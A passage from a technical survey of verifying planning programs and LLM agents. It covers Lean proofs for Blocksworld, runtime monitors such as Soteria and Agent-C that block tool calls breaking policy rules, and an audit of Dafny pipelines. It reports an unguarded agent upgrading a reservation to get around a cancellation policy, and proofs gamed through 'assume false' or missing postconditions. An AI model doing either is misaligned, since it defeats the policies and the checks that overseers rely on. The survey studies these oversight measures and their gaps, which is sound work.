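In Blocksworld, blocks stand in towers on a table, and a hand moves one block at a time. It can lift a block only if the block is clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it. The goal is a list of facts such as "B is on A". DeepSeek wrote a Python program for this domain in Stein and colleagues' earlier experiments. Without the bookkeeping, it comes to this:

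```
solve(start, goal):
    plan = []
    # Phase 1: put every block on the table
    while some block is not on the table:
        choose a clear block x that is on another block y
        plan += [unstack x from y, put x down]
    # Phase 2: build the goal towers
    for each tower in the goal:
        for each block x in it, from the second one upwards:
            plan += [pick up x, stack x on the block below it]
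    return plan
```

The theorem doesn't require plans to be short. Suppose A is on B, B is on C, and the goal is the same tower upside down. The program takes A and B off and puts them on the table, then stacks B on A and C on B, which takes eight actions. Six would be enough, since the hand could put B straight onto A.

A start is valid if the hand is empty, every block is on the table or on exactly one other block, no block has two blocks directly on it, and no tower loops back on itself. The goal must describe towers that obey the same rules. A goal of "A is on B and B is on A" is impossible, so ValidGoal must exclude it.

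The proof for phase 1 uses induction on k, the number of blocks that are on another block. The claim is that from any valid state, every action in phase 1 can run and all the blocks end up on the table.

- If k = 0, every block is already on the table and the loop adds nothing.
- Assume the claim is true for k, and take a valid state with k + 1 such blocks. Pick one of them and go up its tower. The tower is finite and has no loop, so it ends in a clear block x, which is on some block y. The hand is empty, so it can unstack x and put it down. The new state is valid and has only k blocks on other blocks. By assumption, the rest of phase 1 works from there.

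The proof for phase 2 is by induction on the number of blocks stacked so far. The invariant is that the hand is empty, every block still waiting is clear and on the table, the top of the unfinished tower is clear, and everything stacked so far matches the goal. Phase 1 makes this true at the beginning. The next block x is waiting, so the hand can pick it up. The block that x belongs on is the top of the unfinished tower, so the hand can put x there. Now x is the top, and the invariant still holds. The program never moves a stacked block again, so every goal fact is true at the end.

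The proof joins the phases with one more lemma, which is that plan P followed by plan Q can run from a state if P can run from that state and Q can run from the state where P ends. This is Hoare's rule of composition applied to plans, and the conventional software supplies it for every domain.

A person can follow this argument in a few minutes, but a Lean proof must also include the steps a person would skip, such as proving that moving x doesn't change the other towers. GPT-5.6-Sol's proof for its own Blocksworld program therefore needed 42 definitions and lemmas, in addition to the 122 it received.

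### One proof or thousands of checks?

Checking plans one by one takes very little time. The table compares the time GPT-5.6-Sol spent on a proof with the slowest VAL check that Abdulaziz and Lammich recorded in the same domain. The computers and plans were different, so the last column is only a rough guide.

| Domain | Time to produce the proof | Slowest VAL check | Checks possible in that time |
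|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 1,505 s | 0.004 s | 376,000 |
| Rovers | 2,914 s | 0.088 s | 33,000 |
| Logistics | 1,025 s | 0.048 s | 21,000 |

Checking 5,000 Logistics plans would take at most four minutes. Formally verified checkers are also fast. The one in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022), which handles actions with durations, never took more than a second per plan. Saving computer time is therefore a poor reason to prove a planning program correct, especially since the proof times exclude the researchers' own work on the conditions and strategies.

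A better reason is that VAL can check a plan only after it has been generated, so if VAL rejects the plan, the user is safe from a bad plan but still has none. Compiler writers have long faced the same choice between proving a compiler correct once and running a validator after each compilation to compare the output with the source. Xavier Leroy's *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) shows that checking every run gives an equally strong guarantee if the validator has been proved correct, although some compilations may end in an error message. Rinard used both methods in his compiler. He had the agent prove the basic translation correct, so every well-formed program compiles. The compiler checks its optimizations on each run, because it can discard one that fails the check and still produce correct code.

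In *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (2026), Rinard measured the difference in effort when Claude Opus 4.7 built three optimizations both ways in Lean. The proved versions took 8 to 20 times as much of the agent's working time, or about four times as much counting the work on the shared checker. Changes to proved code also tended to break its proofs.

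The proved code was also often slower, because the agent chose simple algorithms and data structures that were easier to reason about. For example, one optimization replaces variables with their known values. The proved version of this optimization took nearly ten times as long as the unproved version and its check combined on the benchmark program that took longest to compile. On a short program, the proved version took only a third as long as the other two combined, because the check took most of that combined time.

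Rinard suggests checking each run while a design is still changing and proving the design correct once it has settled. That seems right for planning programs too. A proof is worth the effort when the domain is stable and failing to produce a plan would cause serious problems, for instance because the system runs unattended. Otherwise, checking each plan with VAL is enough.

VAL is still worth using after a proof. If ValidInit requires an empty ferry, the theorem doesn't apply to a problem that starts with a car aboard, and the program may return a bad plan without warning. Someone has to confirm that each new problem meets the theorem's conditions or check the resulting plan.

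### When the domain is a live code repository

The theorem is about the Lean model, so it applies to the real world only if the model is correct, every action has exactly the effects specified in the model, and the starting state is fully known. None of these conditions holds in a live code repository.

No domain file lists what each possible edit does to a code base, and an edit can break a test in a distant part of the project. Even when a model exists, it may leave out an important rule. Rinard's compiler stored values in a processor register called x18, which macOS reserves for itself. His machine model described the hardware but not the operating system's conventions, so a correctness proof could easily have missed the bug, which an ordinary test found. Language models can't yet be relied on to fix faulty domain models either. In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*,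 Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) gave language models broken domain files and, as tests, plans that should succeed or fail. In the best setting, the repaired files satisfied 92% of these tests on average.

Effects are unpredictable because running the same tests on the same code can give different results. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) attributes such "flaky" tests to outside services, timing, random data and race conditions, where the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) examined 86 tests that had both passed and failed on the same commit. The test code and logs were enough to identify the cause for only 42% of them. Builds also vary, and *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) lists network availability, computing resources and the choice of dependency versions among the causes.

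The starting state goes out of date as soon as a colleague or another agent changes a file. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes STORM, a system that checks for such changes when agents sharing a workspace write their edits. STORM rejects an edit if the files it relied on have changed since the agent read them, and the agent then has to reread them and retry.

The generalized plans that Stein and colleagues prove correct couldn't react like this, because they return the whole plan before the first action runs. A program for a repository would have to choose each action after seeing the result of the last one. Nobody could prove that it always reaches its goal, since the tests might never pass. But it could still be possible to prove something weaker, for example that the program never deploys while "tests passed" is false. This guarantee would hold in practice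 only if the program learned about every edit that cancels a test result, including edits by other people.

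## Checking an agent's tool calls before and during execution: Soteria

A checker can try to keep an agent from taking forbidden steps even when nobody can prove that the agent will reach its goal. Some checkers inspect the agent's workflow before deployment, and others inspect each tool call just before it runs. Soteria checks a plan first and then every tool call.

### Finding dead ends in a workflow graph

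Developers often build agents with frameworks such as LangGraph or CrewAI, which represent a workflow as a graph. Each node is a step, such as a call to a language model, a tool call or a human approval, and each edge is a permitted move to the next step. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, describe a checker that extracts this graph automatically from workflows in four frameworks, so nobody has to write a model by hand. It then checks that:

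1. a path leads from the start to every exit
2. a path leads to some exit from every step that a run can reach
3. every step except an exit has a next step
4. every edge out of a router (a step that picks a branch) carries a condition
5. every tool step lists its tools
6. the graph contains a human approval step.

In one example, the developer of an email assistant adds a drafting step for normal-priority mail but forgets to connect it to the sending step. Normal-priority mail then stops at the drafting step without an error. A test would reveal this only if it used a normal-priority email, but AgentProof finds the dead end without running anything and prints the path that leads to it.

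Xavier and colleagues tried the checker on 18 workflows they wrote themselves. Five had structural defects (27.8%, which the paper gives as 27%), and ten had no human approval step (55.6%, given as 55%). They included the defects deliberately, so these figures don't measure how common such defects are in real workflows.

The human approval check is weak because an approval step anywhere in the graph satisfies it, even on a branch that never leads to a dangerous tool. An optional stricter version deletes all the approval steps and tests whether a path still leads from the start to a sensitive tool, which would mean the agent can use that tool without approval. In LangGraph workflows, AgentProof identifies approval steps by the word "human" in their names, so it would misclassify a step called "manager_sign_off" as a language-model call and raise a false alarm.

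AgentProof can also check rules about the order of steps along every path. One published rule, labelled "Deploy approval", is `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`. In AgentProof's notation, this requires an approval between one deployment and the next, so an agent that deploys once and never gets approval obeys the rule.

### Checking each call before it runs

A workflow graph doesn't show the arguments of a call, such as which account will receive a payment. Checking those takes a runtime monitor, a program that inspects each action as the agent proposes it and can block it. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, let users write rules for such a monitor in three parts:

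| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | the agent is about to transfer money |
| Check | the recipient is not a family member |
| Enforce | ask the user before going ahead |

Instead of asking the user, a rule can stop the agent, run a different action or make the language model reconsider. With such rules, an agent controlling a household robot carried out none of the hazardous instructions in the ten categories tested. Without them, it carried out up to 79% of the instructions in a category. The rules also slightly reduced the share of safe tasks the agent completed, from 58.6% to 54.3%.

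The results for an agent that runs Python code were less clear. The agent tried to run 422 programs in response to risky instructions, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Wang and colleagues judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless. Of the 89 programs that the rules let through, 58 were in two categories in which the agent had not written the faulty code it was told to write.

An AgentSpec rule looks at one proposed action in the current state, but many policies are about sequences, such as "identify the customer before opening an order". Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C for these. Its rules refer to the trace of tool calls:

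| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Before(A, B) | whenever the agent calls A, it has already called B |
| After(A, B) | whenever the agent calls A, it calls B later |
| Seq(A, B) | the run contains a call to A and, later, a call to B |

Each rule can also have conditions on arguments and results, for example that the order belongs to the customer who has just logged in. Before each call runs, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses an SMT solver to test whether any continuation could still satisfy all the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and the language model tries again.

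Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. No run with Agent-C broke a rule. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C raised the share of retail tasks completed within the rules from 76.5% to 80.5%. The difference was larger on 17 extra retail tasks in which the customer wanted something forbidden, such as a refund to the wrong account. Agent-C reduced the number of these tasks in which Sonnet broke the rules from 13 to zero, and the number in which it did the intended harm from five to zero.

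The solver tests only whether some continuation would satisfy the rules, not whether the agent will follow it. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, the agent can still open a file and then stop. Agent-C marks such a run as an error but can't make the agent close the file.

Blocking a call also leaves the agent to work out how to finish the task. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested step-by-step blocking on two small open-weight models. Blocking caught up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely. Dantas and colleagues note that this result still needs independent replication.

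### Soteria's rules

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, address this problem by giving the agent a checked plan to return to when the monitor blocks a call. Their system works in three stages:

1. Once per domain, a language model translates the policy documents and tool descriptions into formal rules. People then check and correct the rules.
2. For each request, a language model writes a plan, and the program verifier Dafny tries to prove that the plan obeys the rules. If the proof fails, the language model sees the error and tries again, with up to eight retries. If no plan passes every check, Soteria uses the one with the strongest partial proof.
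3. The agent carries out the task with the plan as a guide, while a monitor checks every call against the rules.

VeriPlan also checks a language model's plans against translated rules, but its plans have no branches, and it does not enforce the rules while a plan runs.

Some of Soteria's rules are tool contracts, which give a precondition P on a tool's inputs and a postcondition Q on its inputs and outputs. In Hoare's notation, a contract is written {P} call {Q}. The contract for a payment tool might require a positive amount and guarantee a confirmation number.

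The other rules are policy formulas about the whole trace. An airline's policy might say that the agent may cancel a reservation only after confirming that the passenger hasn't flown any part of it:

∀ c: Cancel. ∃ f: NoFlown. f ≺ c ∧ f.reservation = c.reservation ∧ f.result = true

In words, for every cancellation c there is an earlier flown-status check f on the same reservation that returned "true", meaning that no flight has been flown. The sign ≺ means "happened before". A formula can also require that a value came from a particular tool, for example that the agent took a refund amount from a reservation lookup instead of making one up.

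### A cancellation plan with a missing check

Suppose a customer wants to cancel reservation RES123. The policy here has two rules, which are that no flight has been flown and that the customer booked within the last 24 hours. He and colleagues use this plan as an example (in simplified notation):

```
LOOKUP:        resv = Get-Resv(rid)            -> CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE:     hrs = Hours-Diff(resv, now)     -> CHECK_RULES
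CHECK_RULES:   if hrs <= 24                    -> DO_CANCEL
               else                            -> NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL:     res = Cancel-Resv(rid, reason)  -> DONE
DONE:          task completed
NOT_PERMITTED: stop without cancelling
```

This is a guarded transition system, a graph whose nodes are stages of a procedure and whose edges each make at most one tool call. An edge can have a guard, a condition such as "hrs <= 24" that must be true before the plan can follow that edge. The plan never checks whether the passenger has already flown, even though it looks sensible.

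To find the mistake before the agent calls any tool, Soteria has to reason about results that it doesn't have yet. It starts at the first stage and works forward, collecting everything that must be true of the plan's variables at each stage. This collection is the symbolic state, Σ. Moving along an edge adds the edge's guard and the postcondition of its tool call:

Σ(next stage) = Σ(current stage) ∧ guard ∧ Q(tool call)

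If several edges lead to the same stage, Soteria joins their conditions with "or". For the cancellation plan, this gives:

| Stage | What Soteria knows on arrival |
|---|---|
| LOOKUP | rid is a valid reservation number |
| CHECK_AGE | the above, and resv is the record for rid |
| CHECK_RULES | the above, and hrs is the time since booking |
| DO_CANCEL | the above, and hrs ≤ 24 |
| DONE | the above, and the reservation's status is "cancelled" |
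| NOT_PERMITTED | everything known at CHECK_RULES, and hrs > 24 |

A symbolic state, like a Hoare condition, covers every combination of values the tools might return, so one pass checks all the plan's possible runs.

Dafny then checks three things. The next section explains how it finds its proofs.

**Tool contracts.** What is known before a call must imply the tool's precondition (Σ ∧ guard ⇒ P). At DO_CANCEL, for example, the facts in the table must guarantee that the cancellation tool's inputs are acceptable.

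**Progress** requires that each stage be reachable with some possible values and that at least one guard be true whenever the plan gets there. The "if" and "else" at CHECK_RULES cover every value of hrs. If the plan had used hrs < 24 and hrs > 24 instead, neither guard would be true for a booking exactly 24 hours old. The plan would get stuck, so Dafny would reject it.

The symbolic state describes variables but doesn't record which calls the agent has made. To check policies, Soteria therefore adds bookkeeping that exists only in the proof: a step counter, a log for each tool that a policy formula mentions, and a record of which tool results each variable depends on. At every final stage, Dafny must prove each formula from these logs.

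On the path to DONE, the logs look like this:

| Step | Call | Cancellation log | Flown-status log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Get-Resv | empty | empty |
| 1 | Hours-Diff | empty | empty |
| 2 | Cancel-Resv | RES123, step 2 | empty |

The formula requires every cancellation to have an earlier flown-status entry. The one cancellation has no such entry, so the proof fails. The path to NOT_PERMITTED contains no cancellation, so the formula is true there.

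Soteria rejects the plan and tells the language model which rule the plan broke. To follow the rule, the plan must call NoFlown after the lookup. The formula also requires the result to be "true", so the plan needs a branch that stops if the passenger has flown.

Plans can't contain loops. This would be awkward for a coding agent, which often edits and tests code until the tests pass. Its plan would have to list each attempt separately, up to a fixed maximum.

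### Reusable sub-plans

Most requests to an airline combine a few standard procedures. Soteria has a library of verified sub-plans for these procedures, and a plan can call them like tools. For "cancel my reservation and refund me", the language model only has to connect the cancellation sub-plan to the refund sub-plan and specify what happens if either one stops early.

Each sub-plan has a contract, and Dafny uses only that contract when it checks the larger plan. This keeps the proofs small, much like Hoare's rule of composition. But Dafny can prove a rule about calls in two different sub-plans only if their contracts provide the necessary facts.

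He and colleagues measured the effect of sub-plans with GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks. With sub-plans, 65 of 68 plans passed every check within the retry limit, compared with 38 of 60 without them. The median plan shrank from 11 stages to 8, and the share that passed on the first attempt rose from 23% to 49%. The remaining failures were mostly easily fixed syntax errors, whereas without sub-plans the model kept writing plans that broke the policy.

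### Monitoring the agent as it works

A proof about a plan applies only if the agent follows the plan. Soteria shows the agent the plan as a flowchart, which shrinks as results arrive. In the flexible mode, which the experiments used, the agent can depart from the plan, for example to look up a second reservation if the customer mentions one. A strict mode permits only the calls in the plan, so it would block that harmless lookup.

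Because the agent can depart from the plan, the monitor checks each call against the contracts and formulas. Suppose the agent skips the flown-status check:

1. The agent looks up RES123. No rule restricts this, so the call runs.
2. The agent tries to cancel. The monitor adds the proposed call to the trace, finds no earlier flown-status check and blocks the call. The agent gets a message that it must call NoFlown first.
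3. The agent calls NoFlown, which returns "true".
4. The agent tries to cancel again, and the monitor allows it.

The monitor doesn't need a solver, because it evaluates the formulas on the actual calls and results. This takes negligible time compared with running the language model. After each call, the monitor also tests the tool's postcondition. If the tool has broken its contract, Soteria aborts the run, because the proof about the plan relied on that contract.

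Two of the 98 policy formulas in the experiments require the agent to read a file back after writing or editing it. Blocking can't enforce these formulas, because the agent hasn't violated them yet when it writes the file. Soteria proves that the plan includes the later read, then checks the trace again at the end. If the agent departs from the plan and stops before reading the file, that last check comes too late to prevent the violation.

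### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, a newer version of τ-bench. They added 43 tasks from Toolathlon, which take many steps and involve files, documents and a terminal. The four language models were GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

The four baselines were the unguarded language model, AgentSpec, NeMo Guardrails (where a language model judges each call) and Agent Behavioral Contracts (which checks preconditions and invariants during the run). A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking any formula. For Opus, the strongest of the four models, the table compares Soteria with the unguarded model and the most successful baseline.

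| Tasks | Method | Completed | Successful | Violations | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Opus alone | 64.0% | 52.0% | 11 | $0.32 |
| Airline | AgentSpec (best baseline) | 62.0% | 56.0% | 7 | $0.34 |
| Airline | Soteria | 88.0% | 88.0% | 0 | $0.80 |
| Retail | Opus alone (best baseline) | 53.5% | 46.5% | 17 | $0.37 |
| Retail | Soteria | 90.4% | 90.4% | 0 | $0.64 |
| Toolathlon | Opus alone (best baseline) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 34 | $0.97 |
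| Toolathlon | Soteria | 18.6% | 18.6% | 0 | $0.43 |

Soteria had the highest success rate for every model on every set of tasks. The largest of its twelve leads was 43.9 percentage points, with Opus on the retail tasks. With Gemini 3 Flash, its lead on the same tasks was only 7 points (45.6% against 38.6%).

Avoiding violations explains only a small part of Opus's improvement on retail, since the share of tasks it completed at all also rose from 53.5% to 90.4%. Without a plan, Opus often gathered all the information it needed and then stopped without finishing the task. It transferred 23 customers to a human agent, and it called the required tool in only 57% of the tasks that needed a change, compared with 100% with Soteria.

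The baseline may have been unusually weak, though. In the experiment by Kamath et al., Sonnet 4.5, an older model, completed 76.5% of retail tasks within the rules without a guardrail. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different versions of the benchmark and different rules. He et al. also ran the models at low reasoning effort where that setting was available. At a higher setting, Opus might have needed less help from a plan.

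Soteria costs more in conversations because it writes a new plan every time the customer replies. With GPT-5.4-mini, it raised the cost of an airline task from about 3 cents to 12.5 cents. For Opus, the cost per successful task is a fairer measure. Soteria lowered that cost from $0.80 to $0.71 on retail tasks but raised it from $0.61 to $0.90 on airline tasks.

On Toolathlon, Soteria cut the cost by more than half, but Opus completed only 8 of the 43 tasks with it, compared with 13 alone. Opus obeyed every rule in only five of those 13, so it still had more successful tasks with Soteria. Haiku also completed fewer tasks with Soteria, four instead of seven, while the other two models completed at least as many as before.

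Some of the rules could have blocked correct work. One formula, meant to protect data files, forbids any terminal command that contains both "rm" (the delete command) and a file extension such as ".csv". As written, it would block `python format.py data.csv`, because "format" contains the letters "rm". He and colleagues don't report how often the monitor rejected harmless calls, so it's unclear whether such rules caused the drop.

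### How much did verifying the plans help?

He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time and measured the results on the 50 airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: successful | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash: successful | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| + verification with Dafny | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| + sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
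| + monitor | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Verifying the plans added one successful task for GPT-5.4-mini and none for Gemini, and most of the violations remained. Nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's plans passed verification once sub-plans were available, so bad plans are unlikely to be the main cause, and the agents were probably departing from their plans. Adding the monitor then removed every remaining violation and raised success more than all the earlier additions combined.

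The experiment doesn't include a monitor without a verified plan, and its baselines don't include Agent-C, which also blocks forbidden sequences of calls. It is therefore unknown how much verification adds to a good monitor. A verified plan might help an agent recover after a blocked call, as He and colleagues argue, but an unverified plan might help nearly as much.

Soteria's success rate was also only slightly higher than AgentSpec's when He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini. To save money, they allowed three planning retries instead of eight. Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. AgentSpec still averaged 4.4 violations per run, while Soteria had none.

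### What 100% conformance means

Soteria's runs were 100% conformant for all four models: no run violated any of the 98 formulas. But the monitor enforces those same formulas, so if it works correctly and blocks every violation it can, the score should be at or near 100%. The result is good evidence that the monitor works, but it doesn't show that the formulas accurately express the policies.

People had compared the formulas with the policy documents clause by clause, which took a few hours for each set of tasks. They still had to correct some formulas and add missing ones when they audited the results. The published versions also have gaps:

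- In the paper's longer example plan, an insured passenger can cancel for health or weather reasons. The formula requires only that the passenger has insurance, so any reason will do.
- Compensation should be $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formulas accept either amount in both cases.
- No formula requires the customer to confirm a change before the agent makes it. Kamath and colleagues handled this by adding a tool that records the customer's approval in the trace.

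In one test, an agent without guardrails upgraded a reservation to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy does not permit, but none of the 24 airline formulas forbids it. The monitor will allow the cancellation if the agent upgrades the reservation, looks it up again and confirms that no flight has been flown.

The formulas can also accept a check that is out of date. Written in the same style, the rule "test before you deploy" from the release example would be:

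∀ d: Deploy. ∃ t: RunTests. t ≺ d ∧ t.result = pass

The faulty release plan satisfies this formula, because the tests did pass before the agent edited the configuration. The formula also has to rule out an edit between the tests and the deployment:

∀ d: Deploy. ∃ t: RunTests. t ≺ d ∧ t.result = pass ∧ ¬∃ e: Edit. (t ≺ e ∧ e ≺ d)

Soteria's notation can express this, but none of the 98 formulas includes such a condition. Even the corrected formula misses a colleague's edits, because the trace contains only the agent's tool calls. To catch those edits, another rule would have to require the agent, before it deploys, to call a tool that compares the current files with the tested ones.

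## What a verified program has been proved to do: an audit of Dafny pipelines

Soteria uses Dafny to check plans, but Dafny is normally used to check programs. It is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and its compiler can translate programs into Python, Java and other common languages. Some researchers therefore have a language model write a program in Dafny, verify it, and give the user the translation. They often report the share of programs that Dafny accepted, but that number means little unless the reader knows what each specification required Dafny to prove.

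### How Dafny checks a loop

This method returns the largest number in a list:

```
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |nums| ==> nums[k] <= m
  ensures m in nums
{
  m := nums[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |nums|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |nums|
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> nums[k] <= m
    invariant m in nums
  {
    if nums[i] > m { m := nums[i]; }
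    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line gives the precondition that the list isn't empty (`|nums|` is its length). The `ensures` lines give the postconditions that no element is larger than the result `m` and that `m` is one of the elements. With only the first postcondition, the method could return a number larger than anything in the list.

A list can have any length, so Dafny can't follow the loop pass by pass. It relies on the loop invariants, which must be true when the loop starts and after every pass. Here they state that i stays within bounds, that m is at least as large as every element before position i, and that m is an element of the list.

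Dafny turns the code and its annotations into formulas called verification conditions. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2025) gives the general pattern for loops. For this method, the pattern gives the following conditions, where n is the length of the list and I stands for all three invariants together.

| Condition | Formula | Why it is true here |
|---|---|---|
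| Start | n > 0 ⇒ I, with i = 1 and m = nums[0] | nums[0] is the only element before position 1 |
| Each pass | I ∧ i < n ⇒ I, with i + 1 in place of i and the larger of m and nums[i] in place of m | the new m is at least as large as the old m and nums[i] |
| End | I ∧ i ≥ n ⇒ both postconditions | i can only be n, so "every element before i" means every element |
| Termination | n − i falls on every pass and never drops below zero | i rises by one each time and stops at n |

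Dafny must also prove that every index, such as the i in nums[i], is within the list's bounds. It proves termination separately, through the termination condition, because a Hoare triple does not cover it.

Dafny sends these conditions through an intermediate language, Boogie, to the SMT solver Z3, which searches for a counterexample to each. A counterexample to the end condition would be a list in which every element is at most m but some element is greater than m, or in which m both is and isn't an element. No such list exists, so the condition holds for lists of every length.

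Without the middle invariant, the code is still correct, but Dafny rejects it. The end condition now fails for nums = [5, 3, 7], i = 3 and m = 5. The program never reaches that state, because m is 7 by then, but the two remaining invariants allow it. This is a false reject, so the annotations need fixing, not the code. According to the official Dafny guide, such cases can be difficult to tell from real bugs.

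Nezamabadi and colleagues note that earlier research found soundness bugs in both Dafny's verifier and its compiler. They built a new compiler and verification condition generator for part of the language, and proved both correct in a proof assistant.

### Writing, checking and repairing

A language model rarely gets all the annotations right the first time, so most systems send Dafny's errors back to it. For the largest-number method, the exchange might go like this:

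| Attempt | What the model writes | Dafny's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the code, without invariants | can't prove the postconditions |
| 2 | adds the invariants about m | an index in an invariant may be out of range |
| 3 | adds 1 <= i <= \|nums\| | accepted |

The executable code was correct from the start, and the repairs changed only the annotations. In other cases, the error reveals a bug in the code that the model has to fix.

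*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs this loop automatically. Each problem comes with a specification, which the model must not change.

1. A language model reads the problem, the specification and notes on earlier attempts, then writes the whole file.
2. A program confirms that all the original `requires` and `ensures` clauses are still there.
3. The program also searches for commands that skip the proof. One of these is `assume`, which makes Dafny treat a statement as true. After `assume false`, Dafny can prove anything.
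4. Dafny tries to verify the file.
5. A second language model looks for other tricks, such as redefining a predicate so that it is always true.

If any step fails, the first model gets the reason and tries again, up to 20 times in all. Step 2 alone would allow an extra precondition such as `requires false`, which makes every program provable, but the benchmark's scoring rejects any change to the specification.

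Breen and colleagues tested the loop on 250 competition problems. GPT-5.5 produced a verified program for 11.6% of them when asked once. AxDafny produced one for 56.4% of all the problems, but for only 28% of the hard ones.

They also translated the verified programs into Python and ran the competition's own tests. Of the 127 verified solutions to easy and medium problems, only 38 passed. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. The specifications described the correct output but set no limit on how long a program could take to produce it. Dafny's translation into Python also made some programs slower.

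### Three questions about a verified program

When a language model writes the specification as well as the code, it may specify too little. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, audited two pipelines of this kind, one of them their own. They asked three questions about each program:

1. Does the verifier accept it?
2. Does its proof refer to the separate specification?
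3. Does that specification match what the user wanted?

The second question applies to pipelines that keep the specification in its own file, usually as a named predicate (a function that returns true or false). A method passes the reference check if it has at least one `ensures` clause and at least one of those clauses names a predicate or function from the specification file. In symbols, if the clauses are E₁, …, Eₙ and the specification file is S, the check is:

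n ≥ 1 ∧ ∃i: names(Eᵢ) ∩ definitions(S) ≠ ∅

The check only reads the text of the program, so it takes less than 10 milliseconds and needs no solver.

Vempaty and colleagues illustrate the questions with the largest-number task. Suppose the specification file contains this correct definition:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, m: int)
{
  m in nums && forall k :: 0 <= k < |nums| ==> nums[k] <= m
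}
```

The model then writes this method:

```
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
{
  m := 0;
}
```

Dafny accepts the program. The method has no postcondition, so Dafny only has to prove that the method finishes without a run-time error. The predicate is correct, but nothing connects it to the method, so the method fails the reference check.

In the next version, the method does refer to the predicate, but the predicate is too weak:

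```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, m: int)
{
  m >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, m)
{
  m := 0;
}
```

This passes both the verifier and the reference check, but it returns 0 for [5, 3, 7]. The predicate would also make Dafny reject a correct method, because the largest number in [-3, -1] is negative.

The reference check can be wrong in both directions. The fully annotated method at the start of this section fails it because its postconditions are written inside the method and don't refer to a separate predicate. Vempaty and colleagues stress that failing the check doesn't make a proof worthless. The check also passes a predicate that is always true.

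### Verified programs without postconditions

*Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation* (Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula, 2025) describes the first pipeline in the audit, a chatbot that discusses a task with the user in ordinary language, writes and verifies a Dafny program that the user doesn't see, and returns Python. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its programs passed all the tests for 77% of the 164 tasks in HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems. When the same model wrote Python directly, it passed all the tests for 86%.

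Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt the pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it ten times on every problem in HumanEval and two harder benchmarks. The last two rows of the table show shares of the accepted programs.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Has any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
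| Passes the reference check | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, Dafny accepted nearly every program, but about 95% of the accepted ones had no postcondition. For those programs, Dafny proved that they would finish and avoid errors such as an out-of-range index, which is useful but doesn't establish that they compute the right answer.

The cause is probably the prompt. The example it gives the model to imitate is a method with a description but no postcondition, followed by a few tests written as `expect` statements. Dafny assumes these statements are true during verification and checks them only when the program runs. Li and colleagues did have stronger specifications in mind. Their paper opens with a method whose postcondition requires its result to equal that of a separately defined function, and a method like that would pass the reference check. But the prompt's example has no such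 postcondition, and Opus 4.7 copied the example.

The 1.9% is poor evidence about whether language models can write useful postconditions, because this pipeline never asked for them. Vempaty and colleagues take the result to show a flaw in using acceptance rate as a measure, not a flaw in the pipeline. They tested only one model and didn't try a different prompt, so they can't say how much of the gap the prompt explains.

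Dafny's acceptance rate is a poor guide to whether programs are correct. Dafny accepted more than 90% of attempts on both HumanEval and LiveCodeBench. About 93% of the accepted HumanEval programs passed the basic tests, which is close to the acceptance rate, but 38% of the accepted LiveCodeBench programs that could run on the tests failed them. The HumanEval programs were usually right because Opus 4.7 is good at easy problems, and the proofs contributed little.

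Programs with a postcondition passed the tests less often than those without one (80% versus 94% on HumanEval). The model may have written postconditions mainly for harder problems, so this difference doesn't show that writing them causes mistakes.

### Specifications that miss the requirement

The second pipeline is Vempaty and colleagues' own. Separate agents plan the program, write the specification, write the code and prove it correct. The pipeline runs the reference check inside its repair loop and discards any proof that fails, so all 18,008 components it verified in the study pass the check.

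To test whether the specifications were also right, the researchers ran the pipeline on two sets of Rust problems and tried the resulting programs on hidden tests. They counted a program as fully verified only if every component had a proof that passed the reference check.

| Benchmark | Attempts | Fully verified | Verified but failed the tests | Share of verified programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
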